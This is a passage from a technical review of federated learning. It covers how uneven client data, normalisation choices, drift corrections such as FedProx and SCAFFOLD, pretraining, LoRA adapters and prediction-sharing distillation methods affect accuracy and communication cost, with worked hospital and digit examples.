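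If clients hold different classes, their batches have different means. Suppose a signal averages 2 at one client and 6 at another, with a standard deviation of 1 at both. Batch normalisation turns a signal of 4 into +2 at the first client and −2 at the second. Testing uses the overall mean of 4, so the same signal becomes 0, and the later layers receive different inputs from those they learned from.

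Hsieh and colleagues measured the difference on CIFAR-10 with two clients. In the network's first layer, the clients' batch means differed by 6% to 51%, compared with 1% to 5% for shuffled data. Group normalisation calculates its mean and standard deviation within each image, so neither depends on the other images in the batch. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of both kinds of normalisation on the same small network, now with five clients holding two classes each.

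| Normalisation | Averaging | Shuffled data | Two classes per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | every step | 79.5 | 67.1 |
| Group | every step | 78.9 | 79.2 |
| Batch | FedAvg, 20 local steps | 80.3 | 50.2 |
| Group | FedAvg, 20 local steps | 79.7 | 70.0 |

Changing the normalisation removed all of the accuracy loss when clients averaged at every step. Under FedAvg, about ten points of loss remained, probably due to drift. A comparison of FedAvg with distillation can therefore depend on the choice of normalisation. If the FedAvg baseline uses batch normalisation, changing the normalisation would avoid some of its loss without distillation.

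### Averaging between neighbours

*How Network Topology and Data Heterogeneity Shape Decentralized Learning* (Palmieri, Valerio and colleagues, 2026) analyses a scheme with no server, in which each client repeatedly takes the unweighted average of its own model and its neighbours' models, then trains on its own data. A client's long-run influence on the result is proportional to its number of neighbours plus one.

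Suppose the three hospitals form a chain, with B in the middle. A and C have one neighbour each and B has two, so their influences are in the ratio 2 : 3 : 2, or 29%, 43% and 29%. With a server, FedAvg would weight them at 60%, 30% and 10%. Hospital A supplies most of the images but has no more influence than C, and tuberculosis cases count for more only because the chest clinic is in the middle. Clients could correct for this by weighting the models they receive, but they would need to know each other's dataset sizes and the shape of the network.

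Palmieri and colleagues found that the network connecting the clients made almost no difference when the clients held similar data, but that its size and connections mattered when the data were uneven. *Improved Convergence Analysis of Topology Dependence in Decentralized SGD* (2026) reports a test with 25 clients on Fashion-MNIST in which accuracy depended on the network in both cases. Whether the network matters with even data may therefore depend on which networks and training settings are used. *Tight Analysis of Decentralized SGD* (2026) proves that without batch noise, differences between clients are the only source of lasting error, and that the network affects the form this error takes.

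*Decentralized Gossip Learning and Federated Averaging for Histopathology Image Classification* (2026) compared networks of six clients on tissue images by ROC-AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive image above a random negative one. A ring scored 0.846, a network with three neighbours per client 0.868, a fully connected network 0.875 and a server 0.880. Halving the learning rate raised the ring's score to 0.877, which closed most of its gap with the server. Differences between networks are hard to interpret unless the experimenter tunes the learning rate separately for each one.

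### What FedProx and SCAFFOLD correct

FedProx and SCAFFOLD are the two standard corrections for drift. FedProx adds a penalty to each client's loss for moving away from the server's model:

F_k(w) + (λ/2) · ‖w − w_server‖²

In the two-client example, if the clients minimise this penalised loss exactly, training settles at 6.2 with λ = 1, 7.1 with λ = 4 and 7.6 with λ = 10, approaching 8 only as λ grows without limit. A larger λ also makes the clients move less, so the remaining distance shrinks by 65% per round at λ = 1 but by only 19% at λ = 10. Taking fewer local steps has much the same effect. Wang proved that, for quadratic losses, FedProx and plain local training offer the same worst-case trade-off between speed and error if the server scales its own step appropriately.

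Experiments with FedProx have given small and mixed results. *FedXCrop* (2026) tested it on a crop disease classifier. A weak penalty changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points at three levels of skew. A penalty a hundred times stronger reduced accuracy from 98.1% to 97.4% at α = 0.1.

SCAFFOLD corrects the direction of each local step. Client k keeps a record c_k of its own recent gradient, the server keeps the average c of these records, and each local step becomes

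w ← w − η · (∇F_k(w) − c_k + c)

At the joint optimum of the two-client example, the clients' slopes are 8 and −8. Once the records are accurate, c_1 = 8, c_2 = −8 and c = 0. Both corrected slopes are then zero, so neither client moves from the optimum at 8, however many local steps it takes.

SCAFFOLD therefore removes the error that FedProx only reduces, but it has limits. *Characterizing Client-Independent Stationary Bias for SCAFFOLD and FedAvg in Federated Learning* (2026) shows that noise from small batches still shifts the result, and that part of this shift remains however many clients take part. SCAFFOLD also needs an up-to-date record for every client, which a phone that joins only once can't provide. Even a perfect correction only reaches the minimum of F, so Hospital C would still have 10% of the weight, and a hospital outside the federation would still face the participation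 gap.

No correction works best on every dataset. *Benchmarking Federated Learning and Knowledge Distillation for Point Cloud Classification* (2026) tested methods on three-dimensional shapes divided by class among five clients. On one dataset, FedAvg reached 58.5% accuracy and FedDyn, which adds an adjustable correction to each client's loss, reached 66.0%, compared with 92.3% for central training. On a clinical dataset, FedAvg did better than FedDyn, at 69.6% compared with 58.3%.

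### How far pretrained models reduce the loss

Most of these experiments started from random parameters. Developers now more often start from a model pretrained on a large public dataset, which can make uneven data much less harmful. In *Federated Learning with Workload Reduction through Partial Training of Client Models* (2025), ten clients took networks pretrained on other images and trained them on CIFAR-10. Pretraining helped most under strong skew and kept the clients' models more similar to one another. *Initialization Is Critical* (2026) measured less drift with a pretrained model that forecasts electricity demand in most rounds, though not in the first few.

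A likely reason is that a good starting model needs only small changes. The clients' gradients may also conflict less. In Wang's analysis, the error is proportional to the size of these gradients at the joint optimum, and they are zero if one model fits every client's data perfectly. *Widening the Network Mitigates the Impact of Data Heterogeneity on FedAvg* (2025) proves a related result, that the effect of uneven data disappears as a network becomes infinitely wide.

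Real networks still lose some accuracy. In *FedLWS* (2025), a pretrained network trained with FedAvg reached 91.3% on CIFAR-10 at α = 1 and 86.7% at α = 0.1, compared with 66.8% and 64.0% on CIFAR-100. *FedXCrop* started from a model pretrained on ImageNet and reached about 98% at α = 0.1, so skew lowered its accuracy by at most about two points.

Some high scores are weak evidence about federated training, because the starting model had already learned the task. *Federated Lightweight Fine-Tuning* (Achanta and Reed, 2026) started from a network that scored 94.4% on CIFAR-10 after central training. When *FedXCrop* used a similar starting point, its federated model reached 98.9%, but the paper warns against counting this as a federated result. If the hospitals could train such a model centrally, they would not need federated learning.

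Pretraining can also fail to protect a model. When Zhao and colleagues continued training a CIFAR-10-pretrained network with FedAvg on highly skewed data, its accuracy fell. The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) finds no consensus on the best starting parameters and warns that pretraining may introduce its own bias if the pretraining data differ from the clients' data. A model pretrained on everyday photographs may therefore help less with chest X-rays.

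### Adapters for language models

Training and sending a large language model in full takes a lot of computation and bandwidth, so clients often train only a small addition. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and adds the product of two small matrices, B and A. Averaging these matrices separately can destroy what the clients have learned. For example, if the matrices are single numbers, client 1 might learn B = 1 and A = 1, while client 2 learns B = −1 and A = −1. Both clients have learned the same addition, since both products equal 1, but the averages of B and A are both 0, so the product of the averages is also 0.

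The server can instead average the products of the clients' pairs of small matrices. The result is usually too complex for a single pair to represent, and *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* argues that this can make training unstable. The paper adds that clients often use optimisers that adapt their steps to past gradients, and that these gradient histories also diverge on uneven data. It compared several methods on even data and on a Dirichlet split with α = 0.5. The tasks were judging whether a sentence is grammatical, recognising questions with the same meaning, and solving school mathematics problems.

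| Method | Grammar, even → uneven (%) | Matching questions (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating all weights | 83.6 → 83.0 | 84.4 → 82.1 | 35.0 → 32.3 |
| FedIT (averages B and A separately) | 71.2 → 65.4 | 78.9 → 72.4 | 31.3 → 28.2 |
| FLoRA (averages the products) | 84.7 → 75.1 | 86.3 → 77.1 | 39.8 → 37.2 |
| FR-LoRA (averages the products) | 83.9 → 79.4 | 88.2 → 80.1 | 44.3 → 39.2 |

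The first two tasks used a fairly small language model with 50 clients, and the mathematics task used Llama-2-7B with four. (For Llama, "all weights" means all the weights in the layers that the adapters modify.) On the first two tasks, the adapters lost more accuracy than full training did. On mathematics, FR-LoRA lost the most but was still the most accurate method on uneven data, so a smaller loss does not always mean higher accuracy. The paper also proposes a competing method, which creates an incentive to show that existing adapters are fragile.

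Ye, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Customization of Large Models*, found that how much uneven data lowers the score depends on what is added to the model. They trained the language model GPT-2 Medium with ten clients to turn tables into sentences, and scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with reference texts. Small extra layers (another type of adapter) scored 32.2 when the clients' data were even, but 23.1 when 80% of each client's data came from one source. The score for prefix-tuning, which leaves the model unchanged and learns vectors that steer its attention, fell only from 45.6 to 44.4. FedProx improved prefix-tuning by 1.5% to 2% with this uneven data.

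### Feature skew

Much less evidence exists for feature skew. *Joint Domain-Class Modeling for Federated Learning Under Feature Skew* (Najafi, Tavassolipour and Shariatpanahi, 2026) used PACS, which shows the same classes as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Each client had images in only one style. With a small network trained from scratch, FedAvg scored 67.9% to 69.4% in three settings, and SCAFFOLD scored 0.7 to 1.9 points higher. These are the best test scores from any round, so they are probably somewhat optimistic.

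Najafi and colleagues also tried giving the model several outputs for each class, so that a sketched dog and a photographed dog could use different ones. This raised FedAvg's accuracy on PACS by 0.7 to 2.6 points. They did not train on shuffled images for comparison, so it is unclear how much of FedAvg's remaining error comes from feature skew rather than the difficulty of the task.

Pretraining may help here too, if the network already represents a class in the same way whatever its style. *OvA-LP* (2025) relies on this by keeping a pretrained network fixed and training only simple classifiers on top of it. The paper acknowledges that the method can't compensate for a weak pretrained network. For the hospitals, the benefit would depend largely on whether the network had learned to ignore differences between scanners during pretraining.

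## How clients share predictions instead of parameters

Clients can avoid averaging models that have drifted apart by exchanging predictions instead. Each client keeps its own parameters and learns from the outputs of the others' models. Jeong, Oh and colleagues (2018) proposed the first such scheme, federated distillation, in *Communication-Efficient On-Device Machine Learning*. In *FedMD*, Li and Wang (2019) had clients compare their predictions on a common dataset. Lin, Kong and colleagues (2020) introduced FedDF in *Ensemble Distillation for Robust Model Fusion in Federated Learning*. Clients in FedDF still exchange parameters, but the server adds distillation.

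| Scheme | What clients send | Who learns from it | On which inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeong and colleagues | average output for each class | every client | its own private data |
| FedMD | scores on reference data | every client | the reference data |
| FedDF | parameters | the server's model | unlabelled reference data |

### Average outputs for each class

Distillation normally compares teacher and student on the same input, but clients with private data have no inputs in common. Jeong and colleagues therefore compared outputs class by class:

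1. Each client trains on its own data. As it does so, it records the probabilities that its model gives for each example and averages them separately for each true class.
2. The client sends these averages to the server. With ten classes, they are ten lists of ten numbers.
3. For each client, the server averages the lists from all the other clients and sends back the result.
4. The client goes on training, now with two targets for every example.

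For an example of class y, the client's loss is

CE(y, q) + γ · CE(t_y, q)

where q is its own prediction, t_y is the other clients' average output for class y, and γ sets the weight of the second target.

Suppose Hospital B's average output for tuberculosis images is 5% pneumonia, 90% tuberculosis and 5% tumour, and Hospital C's is 15%, 70% and 15%. Hospital A receives the average of the two, 10%, 80% and 10%, and uses it as the target whenever it trains on a tuberculosis image. Textbook cases and ambiguous shadows get the same target, which removes most of the detail that makes soft labels useful. A hospital with no tuberculosis images would never use the tuberculosis target.

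Jeong and colleagues tested the scheme on MNIST digits. They gave each client about 2,000 images, then removed all but five examples of each of three digits. With ten clients, accuracy was 75.2%, compared with 90.6% for FedAvg. With two, it was 72.3%, compared with 80.8%. Each client exchanged 3,200 numbers during training instead of 38.4 million. Lin and colleagues later put the quality loss on MNIST at roughly 15%, which matches the ten-client result. Jeong and colleagues raised accuracy to 86.4% by also giving clients a generator of synthetic digits, but the clients had to send the server a few real images to train it.

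### FedMD and the common dataset

Li and Wang wanted organisations to be able to design their own models and keep the designs to themselves. FedMD requires a labelled public dataset that every client can use:

1. Each client trains its model on the public data and then on its private data.
2. The server picks some public examples, 5,000 per round in the experiments, and each client sends its logits for them.
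3. The server averages the logits for each example, with equal or nearly equal weights, and sends the averages back.
4. Each client trains its model to match these averages on the public examples.
5. Each client trains briefly on its private data again, and the process returns to step 2.

Each client improves its own model, and the server never builds one. Because the averaged predictions differ from image to image, they can carry more information than one target per class.

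Li and Wang tested this with ten differently built networks. In one experiment, the public data were CIFAR-10 and the private data came from CIFAR-100, whose classes fall into broader groups. A client might see only wolves during training but have to classify lions as large carnivores in the test. Across the experiments, accuracy rose by about 20% on average compared with the models after step 1. It usually ended only a few per cent below that of the same models trained on all the clients' private data pooled together. However, the clients had a lot to gain because they held only about 3 to 20 private examples per class.

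If the public data show the same classes as the private data, clients can learn from the public labels without exchanging predictions. *TallyTrain* (Achanta and Reed, 2026) tested this on CIFAR-100 with ten clients and 10,000 labelled public images. Clients that trained on these images as well as their own reached 32.0% accuracy. With FedMD's exchange they reached 31.8%, so the exchange did not improve accuracy. Learning from the public labels can't explain Li and Wang's gains, because their baseline had already trained on those labels.

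Exchanging predictions can also help when the public data have no labels. In *Who to Trust?*, Kovalchuk, Son and colleagues (2025) gave 20 clients 1,000 CIFAR-10 images each, with equal numbers from all ten classes. Clients that trained alone averaged 42.4% accuracy. One round of training on their averaged predictions for 5,000 unlabelled images raised this to 58.0%. But every client had already trained on all ten classes, so each had some basis for predicting every image.

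### FedDF and distillation on the server

A round of FedDF begins like a round of FedAvg:

1. A random group of clients S trains the server's model and returns the new parameters.
2. The server averages them as usual, and the result is the student's starting point.
3. The server takes a batch d of unlabelled reference images, runs every client's model on it, and averages the logits.
4. It adjusts the student to match the averaged logits, then repeats steps 3 and 4 with further batches.
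5. The finished student is the model that the server sends out in the next round.

Let w_k be the parameters from client k, f(w, d) the logits that a model with parameters w computes for the batch, σ the function that turns logits into probabilities, and η the step size. The student's parameters after j updates are

w_j = w_(j−1) − η · ∇ KL( σ( (1/|S|) Σ_(k∈S) f(w_k, d) ) ‖ σ( f(w_(j−1), d) ) )

The gradient ∇ is taken with respect to the student's parameters only, so the clients' models stay fixed while the student trains. The method also weights clients differently in the starting point than in the target, where every client's logits count equally. Hospital C has 10% of the weight in the starting point but one third in the target.

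When clients use different network designs, the server keeps one student model for each design. It averages parameters only among clients with the same design, but it trains every student on the logits from all the clients' models. The clients do no more work than they would in FedAvg.

### Why averaging functions can work better

A network can store the same rule in many ways, and averaging the parameters can weaken a rule that every client has learned. Suppose that a small network turns an image feature x into the score

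z = v_1 · u_1 · x + v_2 · u_2 · x

and gives a class the probability 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Two clients both learn z = 4x. Client 1 stores it in the first pair of parameters (u_1 = v_1 = 2, the others 0), and client 2 stores it in the second pair. If the server averages the parameters, all four become 1 and the score becomes z = 2x.

At x = 1, each client's model gives the class a probability of 98%, but the averaged network gives it only 88%. With ten clients and ten pairs, the averaged score would be 0.4x and the probability 60%. The decision boundary is blurred, meaning that the network's probabilities stay closer to 50% over a wide range of x. The average of the clients' logits is still 4x, however many clients there are and wherever they store the rule.

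Lin and colleagues showed the same effect with two clients and three classes of points in a plane. Averaging the clients' parameters blurred the boundaries between the classes. As an alternative, the researchers distilled the clients' models using 60 random points.

Averaging logits doesn't correct what the clients have learned wrongly, though. For problems with two classes, Lin and colleagues proved that the error of the combined prediction is at most the error of a model trained on the pooled data, plus terms that grow as the clients' distributions move away from the overall one. The student may also fail to match the clients' combined prediction. In tests with three network designs, it came very close on CIFAR-10 but was about 6% behind on ImageNet.

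### FedDF's results on CIFAR-10

The main experiments date from 2020 and used a small network, ResNet-8, trained from scratch. In each round, 8 of the 20 clients made 40 passes over their own data. The reference data were unlabelled CIFAR-100 images. At α = 0.1, FedDF reached 75% accuracy in about 39 rounds, while FedAvg took about 325, FedProx 229 and FedAvg with momentum 224. FedDF's messages are the same size as FedAvg's, so it needed about an eighth as much communication as FedAvg. Central training on all the data reached 86%.

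A related test compared accuracy after 100 rounds. FedDF stayed below 75% at α = 0.1, probably because this test used a fixed learning rate, whereas the first test used a tuned one.

| Method | Normalisation | CIFAR-10, α = 1 | CIFAR-10, α = 0.1 | CIFAR-100, α = 1 | CIFAR-100, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | batch | 76.0 | 62.2 | 35.6 | 29.1 |
| FedAvg | group | 78.6 | 68.4 | 42.5 | 36.7 |
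| FedProx | group | 76.3 | 68.7 | 42.9 | 35.7 |
| FedAvg with momentum | group | 77.8 | 68.6 | 42.8 | 36.3 |
| FedDF | batch | 80.7 | 71.4 | 47.4 | 39.3 |

FedDF was the most accurate method in every column. On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1, it beat ordinary FedAvg by nine points, but changing FedAvg's normalisation cut that lead to about three. This is small compared with the effect pretraining can have.

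FedDF also relies on the parameter averaging that it is meant to improve. At α = 0.1, it scored 71.8% when the student started from the clients' averaged parameters and 62.9% when it started from the previous round's student. FedAvg alone scored 62.4%. The choice of optimiser on the server mattered even more. FedDF reached 71.5% with Adam, which adapts its step size for each parameter, but 57.3% with ordinary gradient steps, which is below FedAvg. The server also used labelled validation images, held back from CIFAR-10, to decide when to stop distilling, and a real server might not have labelled images.

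Lin and colleagues found that FedDF consistently beat FedAvg once the clients trained locally for long enough, for example for more than 40 passes. They argue that longer training makes the clients' models differ more, which improves their combined prediction, whereas FedAvg stops improving or gets worse.

This may explain why Achanta and Reed got the opposite result. In their test on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.5, FedDF averaged 52.3% accuracy late in training and peaked at 66.0%, while the best FedAvg setting averaged 60.5% and peaked at 79.6%. But FedDF's clients made only five updates between exchanges, a small fraction of one pass through their data, while FedAvg's made 250. The test shows that FedDF can do badly when clients exchange models very often, but it provides little evidence about how FedDF performs with long local training, which is the setting Lin and colleagues recommend it for.

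Chadha, Khera and colleagues (2024), in *Training Heterogeneous Client Models using Knowledge Distillation in Serverless Federated Learning*, ran FedMD and FedDF in the same system with 100 clients. When they lowered α from 100 to 0.1 on MNIST, FedMD's accuracy fell by 46.5% on average, while FedDF's best result fell only from 97% to 94.8%. The comparison favours FedDF because its figures come from models on the server, while FedMD's come from the clients' own models, tested on all ten digits just after each client had retrained on its private data. After retraining, a client with mostly 7s would probably have become more likely to answer "7" again.

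Methods that exchange only predictions have a weaker record than FedDF. *Knowledge Distillation for Federated Learning* (Mora, Bellavista and colleagues, 2022) reports that they usually beat clients training alone but not FedAvg, and that the scheme sharing one average prediction per class is far behind. *Knowledge Distillation in Federated Edge Learning* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a round of predictions carries less useful information than a round of parameters. The studies in Freire and colleagues' review report better results, perhaps because many are newer or because failures tend to go unpublished.

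### What the exchange costs

With C classes, m reference inputs per round and P parameters, each client uploads C², m · C or P numbers per round under the three schemes, respectively. Each number normally takes 4 bytes. The table uses a network with 11.7 million parameters, the size of ResNet-18, a common image classifier.

| What a client uploads | 10 classes, 5,000 inputs | 1,000 classes, 5,000 inputs | 1,000 classes, 50,000 inputs |
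|---|---|---|---|
| Class averages (C²) | 400 bytes | 4 MB | 4 MB |
| Scores on reference inputs (m · C) | 0.2 MB | 20 MB | 200 MB |
| Parameters (P) | 47 MB | 47 MB | 47 MB |

The number of rounds matters too. Kovalchuk and colleagues trained a text classifier with 4.3 million parameters by sharing predictions on 2,000 inputs in ten classes. Over 25 rounds, each client uploaded

2,000 inputs × 10 classes × 4 bytes × 25 rounds = 2 MB

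SCAFFOLD needed only five rounds but sent 172 MB, 86 times as much as sharing predictions. On CIFAR-100, with ResNet-18 and 5,000 inputs, sharing predictions sent 50 MB and SCAFFOLD sent 468 MB, about 9 times as much. Part of the gap comes from choosing SCAFFOLD for the comparison, because it sends a correction as large as the model in addition to the model. FedAvg would send about half as much per round.

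For language models, sharing predictions can require more data than sharing parameters. A model that predicts the next token (a word or part of one) makes a prediction at every position in a text, and every token in its vocabulary is a class. Achanta and Reed trained a small language model with 5.84 million parameters and a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens. Each client shared predictions for 8,192 positions per round, which took 67 MB, compared with 23 MB for the parameters. Over the whole of training, FedMD used 1,268 GB per client, while averaging the parameters in every round used 140 GB. FedMD also predicted only 15.8% of tokens correctly, compared with 29.2% for parameter averaging.

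Part of that difference comes from how the clients were connected. Under FedMD, each client sent its predictions to seven others, whereas the figure for parameter averaging is based on one upload and one download. If both methods used a server, sharing predictions would still require transferring 134 MB per round, compared with 47 MB for parameters.

For large models, sending predictions can take less data than sending parameters. A model with a billion parameters takes 4 GB to send, while predictions for 8,192 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 take 1.6 GB. But if the clients train only a small adapter, they can send just the adapter's parameters, which may take less data than the predictions.

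Clients can also compress their predictions. Wu and colleagues describe a method that rounds the numbers and sends only what has changed, which made communication about 100 times more efficient than in earlier schemes. Achanta and Reed sent only the hard label. Each label takes one byte for up to 256 classes and two bytes for up to 65,536, so the message size hardly depends on the number of classes. In the language experiment, this cut communication from FedMD's 1,268 GB to 0.31 GB, and accuracy fell from 15.8% to 15.5%.

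Sharing predictions saves bandwidth partly by giving clients more to compute. In Chadha and colleagues' MNIST experiments, FedMD took 2,673 minutes of computing in total. Clients spent 1,330 of those minutes matching the averaged predictions and 867 retraining on their private data. Mora and colleagues warn that weak devices may be unable to do this extra work, and cite a method in which each client distils from 80,000 public examples before training on its own data. Hospitals can handle the extra computing more easily than phones can, and FedDF removes it from clients by distilling on the server.

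## What clients predict about data they have never seen

When clients share predictions on reference data, they classify images that may be nothing like their own. A standard classifier outputs a prediction for every image, so Hospital B's model makes one even for a tumour. FedDF has the same problem, because the server runs every client's model on every reference image. If the clients' data are very uneven, most of the predictions for an image can come from models that weren't trained on anything like it.

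### Ten clients with one class each

Suppose ten clients train models to recognise handwritten digits. Client 0 has only 0s, client 1 has only 1s, and so on. Each model soon learns to predict its own client's digit for every image. The clients then classify a reference image of a 3, and only client 3 is right. If each model gives its own digit a probability of 1, the average is 0.1 for every digit and a vote ends in a ten-way tie, so the combined prediction contains no information about the image.

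Now suppose the models of clients 2, 5, 8 and 9 each give "3" a probability of 0.02, because the image looks slightly like their own digits, and give their own digit the remaining 0.98. The other models still give their own digit a probability of 1.

| Digit | Average probability |
|---|---|
| 3 | (1 + 4 × 0.02) / 10 = 0.108 |
| 2, 5, 8 and 9 | 0.98 / 10 = 0.098 |
| 0, 1, 4, 6 and 7 | 1 / 10 = 0.100 |

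The right answer now has the highest average. A student that matched these soft labels exactly would classify the image correctly, because only its largest output counts. Hard labels still end in a tie, since every client's top class is unchanged. But the right answer leads the soft-label average by only 0.008, and a few stray probabilities can reverse that. If clients 0, 1 and 4 each gave "8" a probability of 0.04, "8" would have the highest average, at 0.110.

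Shao, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Selective knowledge sharing for privacy-preserving federated distillation without a good teacher*, distinguish two faults in a prediction. A misleading prediction names the wrong class. An ambiguous prediction has high entropy, which for probabilities q_i is

H(q) = −Σ_i q_i · log q_i

The entropy of a prediction is 0 when one class has all the probability, and log 10 (about 2.30) when ten classes share it equally. Client 7's prediction for the 3 has an entropy of 0, so it is not ambiguous, although it is misleading. The combined prediction in the table is correct but extremely ambiguous, with an entropy of 2.30. When clients make confident mistakes, averaging their predictions gives an ambiguous prediction if they disagree and a confident mistake if they agree.

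Averaged predictions can also be ambiguous when the split is less extreme. In *Distillation-Based Semi-Supervised Federated Learning*, Itahara, Nishio and colleagues (2020) divided MNIST among 100 clients so that most had images of about two of the ten digits. Early in training, the entropy of the averaged predictions was above 2.0.

### How much accuracy the exchange recovers

Shao and colleagues tested this situation with ten clients that used different network designs. They took unlabelled reference images of every class from the same datasets as the private images, and tested each client's model on all ten classes. They compared their own method, Selective-FD, which filters out some of the predictions, with five earlier methods. FedMD, FedED and DS-FL share predictions on reference data, while FKD and PLS share one average prediction per class. The table gives percentage accuracy, with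 hard labels before the slash and soft labels after it.

| Data per client | Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class | Local-only training | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| One class | FKD and PLS | 10.0 / 10.0 | 10.0 / 10.0 | 10.0 / 10.0 |
| One class | FedED | 11.5 / 11.9 | 12.5 / 12.5 | 11.8 / 12.0 |
| One class | DS-FL | 19.7 / 35.3 | 17.5 / 36.0 | 10.9 / 12.1 |
| One class | FedMD | 18.9 / 88.7 | 16.5 / 64.6 | 10.7 / 15.8 |
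| One class | Selective-FD | 85.9 / 94.7 | 73.4 / 75.3 | 80.2 / 81.0 |
| Two classes | Local-only training | 20.0 | 19.8 | 19.5 |
| Two classes | FedED | 60.0 / 60.3 | 32.6 / 37.1 | 53.1 / 56.1 |
| Two classes | DS-FL | 25.5 / 47.9 | 23.1 / 39.2 | 33.2 / 52.5 |
| Two classes | FedMD | 26.8 / 95.2 | 41.9 / 74.8 | 62.1 / 84.3 |
| Two classes | Selective-FD | 86.8 / 96.3 | 75.6 / 77.3 | 81.1 / 85.4 |

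With one class per client, FedMD's accuracy on MNIST was 70 percentage points higher with soft labels than with hard ones. This fits the example, in which only the small probabilities identify the 3. On CIFAR-10, the same method was barely more accurate than guessing, even though Shao and colleagues started those clients' networks from models pretrained on ImageNet. The small probabilities from a client that knows only one kind of photograph may contain little information about other kinds. With two classes per client, FedMD reached 84.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A client with two classes has to learn what distinguishes them, which may make its predictions on other images more informative.

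With IID data, all the methods had similar accuracy, at 98.2% to 98.6% on MNIST, 86.1% to 87.3% on Fashion-MNIST and 84.0% to 86.9% on CIFAR-10. Local-only training was also near these levels, so sharing predictions added less than three percentage points. FedMD with soft labels was slightly more accurate than Selective-FD on all three datasets.

FKD and PLS could not improve on local-only training when each client had one class, because each client could use only the average for its own class, and no other client had contributed to that average. With two classes per client, both methods still scored within half a point of local-only training.

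Itahara and colleagues had already found a reason why a little overlap doesn't help. A model trained on very few classes gives almost all the probability to the correct one on its own images, so its average output for those images just repeats their label. They checked this with ten clients on MNIST. When the clients held similar data, the average output for images of a 1 gave more probability to "7", which looks more like a 1, than to "0". When each client had images of only two or three digits, "7" and "0" got about the same probability.

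### Why FedMD and DS-FL differ so much

With hard labels and one class per client, FedMD and DS-FL did about equally badly on MNIST. With soft labels, FedMD led by 53 points. Shao and colleagues don't explain this gap, but the original methods combine soft labels differently. FedMD averages the clients' logits. DS-FL averages their probabilities and then applies another softmax to the averages p̄_i, which is meant to make them less ambiguous:

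q_i = exp(p̄_i / T) / Σ_j exp(p̄_j / T), with T = 0.1

The ten-client example shows how much it can matter whether the server averages logits or probabilities. Suppose each model computes a logit of 10 for its own digit and 0 for the others, except that the models of clients 2, 5, 8 and 9 compute 6.1 for "3". These logits correspond to the earlier probabilities, including the 0.02 that each of those four models gives "3". The average logit is (10 + 4 × 6.1) / 10 = 3.44 for "3" and 1 for every other digit. Applying a softmax to these averages gives "3" a probability of 56%, compared with 10.8% when the server averages probabilities.

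A logit of 6.1 is more than half as large as a competing logit of 10, but softmax turns it into a probability of only 2%. Averaging logits therefore gives a weak resemblance much more influence than averaging probabilities does, and can also amplify a meaningless one.

DS-FL's extra softmax doesn't help here because it leaves the 10.8% unchanged. When C classes have nearly equal averages, the softmax multiplies the differences between their log-probabilities by about 1 / (C · T). At T = 0.1, this factor is 1 for ten classes and 0.1 for 100 classes, so with 100 classes the softmax makes an ambiguous prediction more ambiguous.

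Azuma, Nishio and colleagues (2025) identified the underlying difficulty in *Soft-Label Caching and Sharpening for Communication-Efficient Federated Distillation*. A temperature low enough to sharpen an ambiguous average prediction turns a clear one into almost a hard label, so no single temperature suits every image. They replaced the softmax with a rule that raises each class's average probability to a power and rescales the results to sum to one. With the best setting for each rule, this improved DS-FL on CIFAR-10 by about three points at α = 0.05 and four at α = 0.3. Poor sharpening alone is therefore unlikely to explain a 53-point gap.

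Averaging logits instead of probabilities is a more likely main cause, but the evidence doesn't settle it. Shao and colleagues describe their soft labels as normalised, so their version of FedMD may have averaged probabilities too. Li and Wang expected the choice to make little difference, but their clients had first trained on labelled public data and had private examples of every class they had to predict, so the predictions probably conflicted less.

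Other training settings may have contributed to the low accuracy. Itahara and colleagues reported that DS-FL matched or beat parameter averaging on similarly uneven data, which is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 47.9% on MNIST with two digits per client. Their experiment had ten times as many clients, so several clients held each digit.

### A bound on the harm from bad predictions

Shao and colleagues also derived an upper limit on a client's test loss after distillation. They measure the loss on an image by adding up the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities. It is 0 if the lists are identical and 2 if they have no class in common. Client k gives weight a to its own labelled examples and weight 1 − a to the reference images, whose labels are the clients' combined predictions. The bound assumes that the same image has the same correct label everywhere. With probability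 at least 1 − δ, the test loss is then at most

L_train + √( (2a² / m_k + 2(1 − a)² / m_ref) · log(2/δ) )
+ a · [ λ_k + d(P_k, P_test) ]
+ (1 − a) · [ λ_ref + d(P_ref, P_test) + p_wrong · M + p_right · A ]

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L_train | the weighted loss on the client's own examples and the reference images |
| the square root | an allowance for chance, which shrinks as the numbers of private examples m_k and reference images m_ref grow |
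| λ_k and λ_ref | the lowest combined loss that one model of this design could reach on the test data and the private data, or on the test data and the reference data |
| d(P_k, P_test) and d(P_ref, P_test) | how far the private data and the reference data differ from the test data, on a scale from 0 to 2 |
| p_wrong · M | harm from misleading labels: the share of reference images with a wrong combined prediction, times the average loss of those predictions |
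| p_right · A | harm from ambiguous labels: the share with a correct top class, times the average loss that remains because the prediction is not certain |

The λ terms are zero if the network can represent the correct answer for every image. The allowance for chance is usually small: it is 0.03 with 5,400 private examples, 6,000 reference images, a = 0.5 and δ = 0.05. The rest of the bound depends on how much weight the reference images get. More weight helps if they resemble the test data more than the client's own examples do, but it also exposes the client to more errors in the combined predictions.

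Shao and colleagues demonstrated the trade-off on MNIST with two digits per client. When the reference images had their true labels, the error rate fell steadily as a decreased towards 0. When the labels were combined predictions, the error rate fell at first and then rose, and it was higher throughout than with true labels.

The bound counts both kinds of bad label in the same way. If a combined prediction gives the true class a probability of q, its loss is 2(1 − q), whether or not that class is ranked first. For the image of a 3, q is 0.108, so the loss is 1.78. This is close to the maximum of 2 for a completely confident mistake, even though the label is correct and a student could still learn the right answer from it.

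This also makes the bound too loose to predict accuracy. In the ten-client example, d(P_k, P_test) can reach 1.8 for a flexible network, because the client has no data on nine of the ten digits. If every reference image had a label like the one for the 3, the bound would be about 1.8, the same as the loss from random guessing. The proof is also incomplete. It uses an inequality for a model fixed in advance, but training fits the model to the same examples, so a complete bound would need another term. The formula is still useful for listing what can go wrong.

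### Filtering out unfamiliar images

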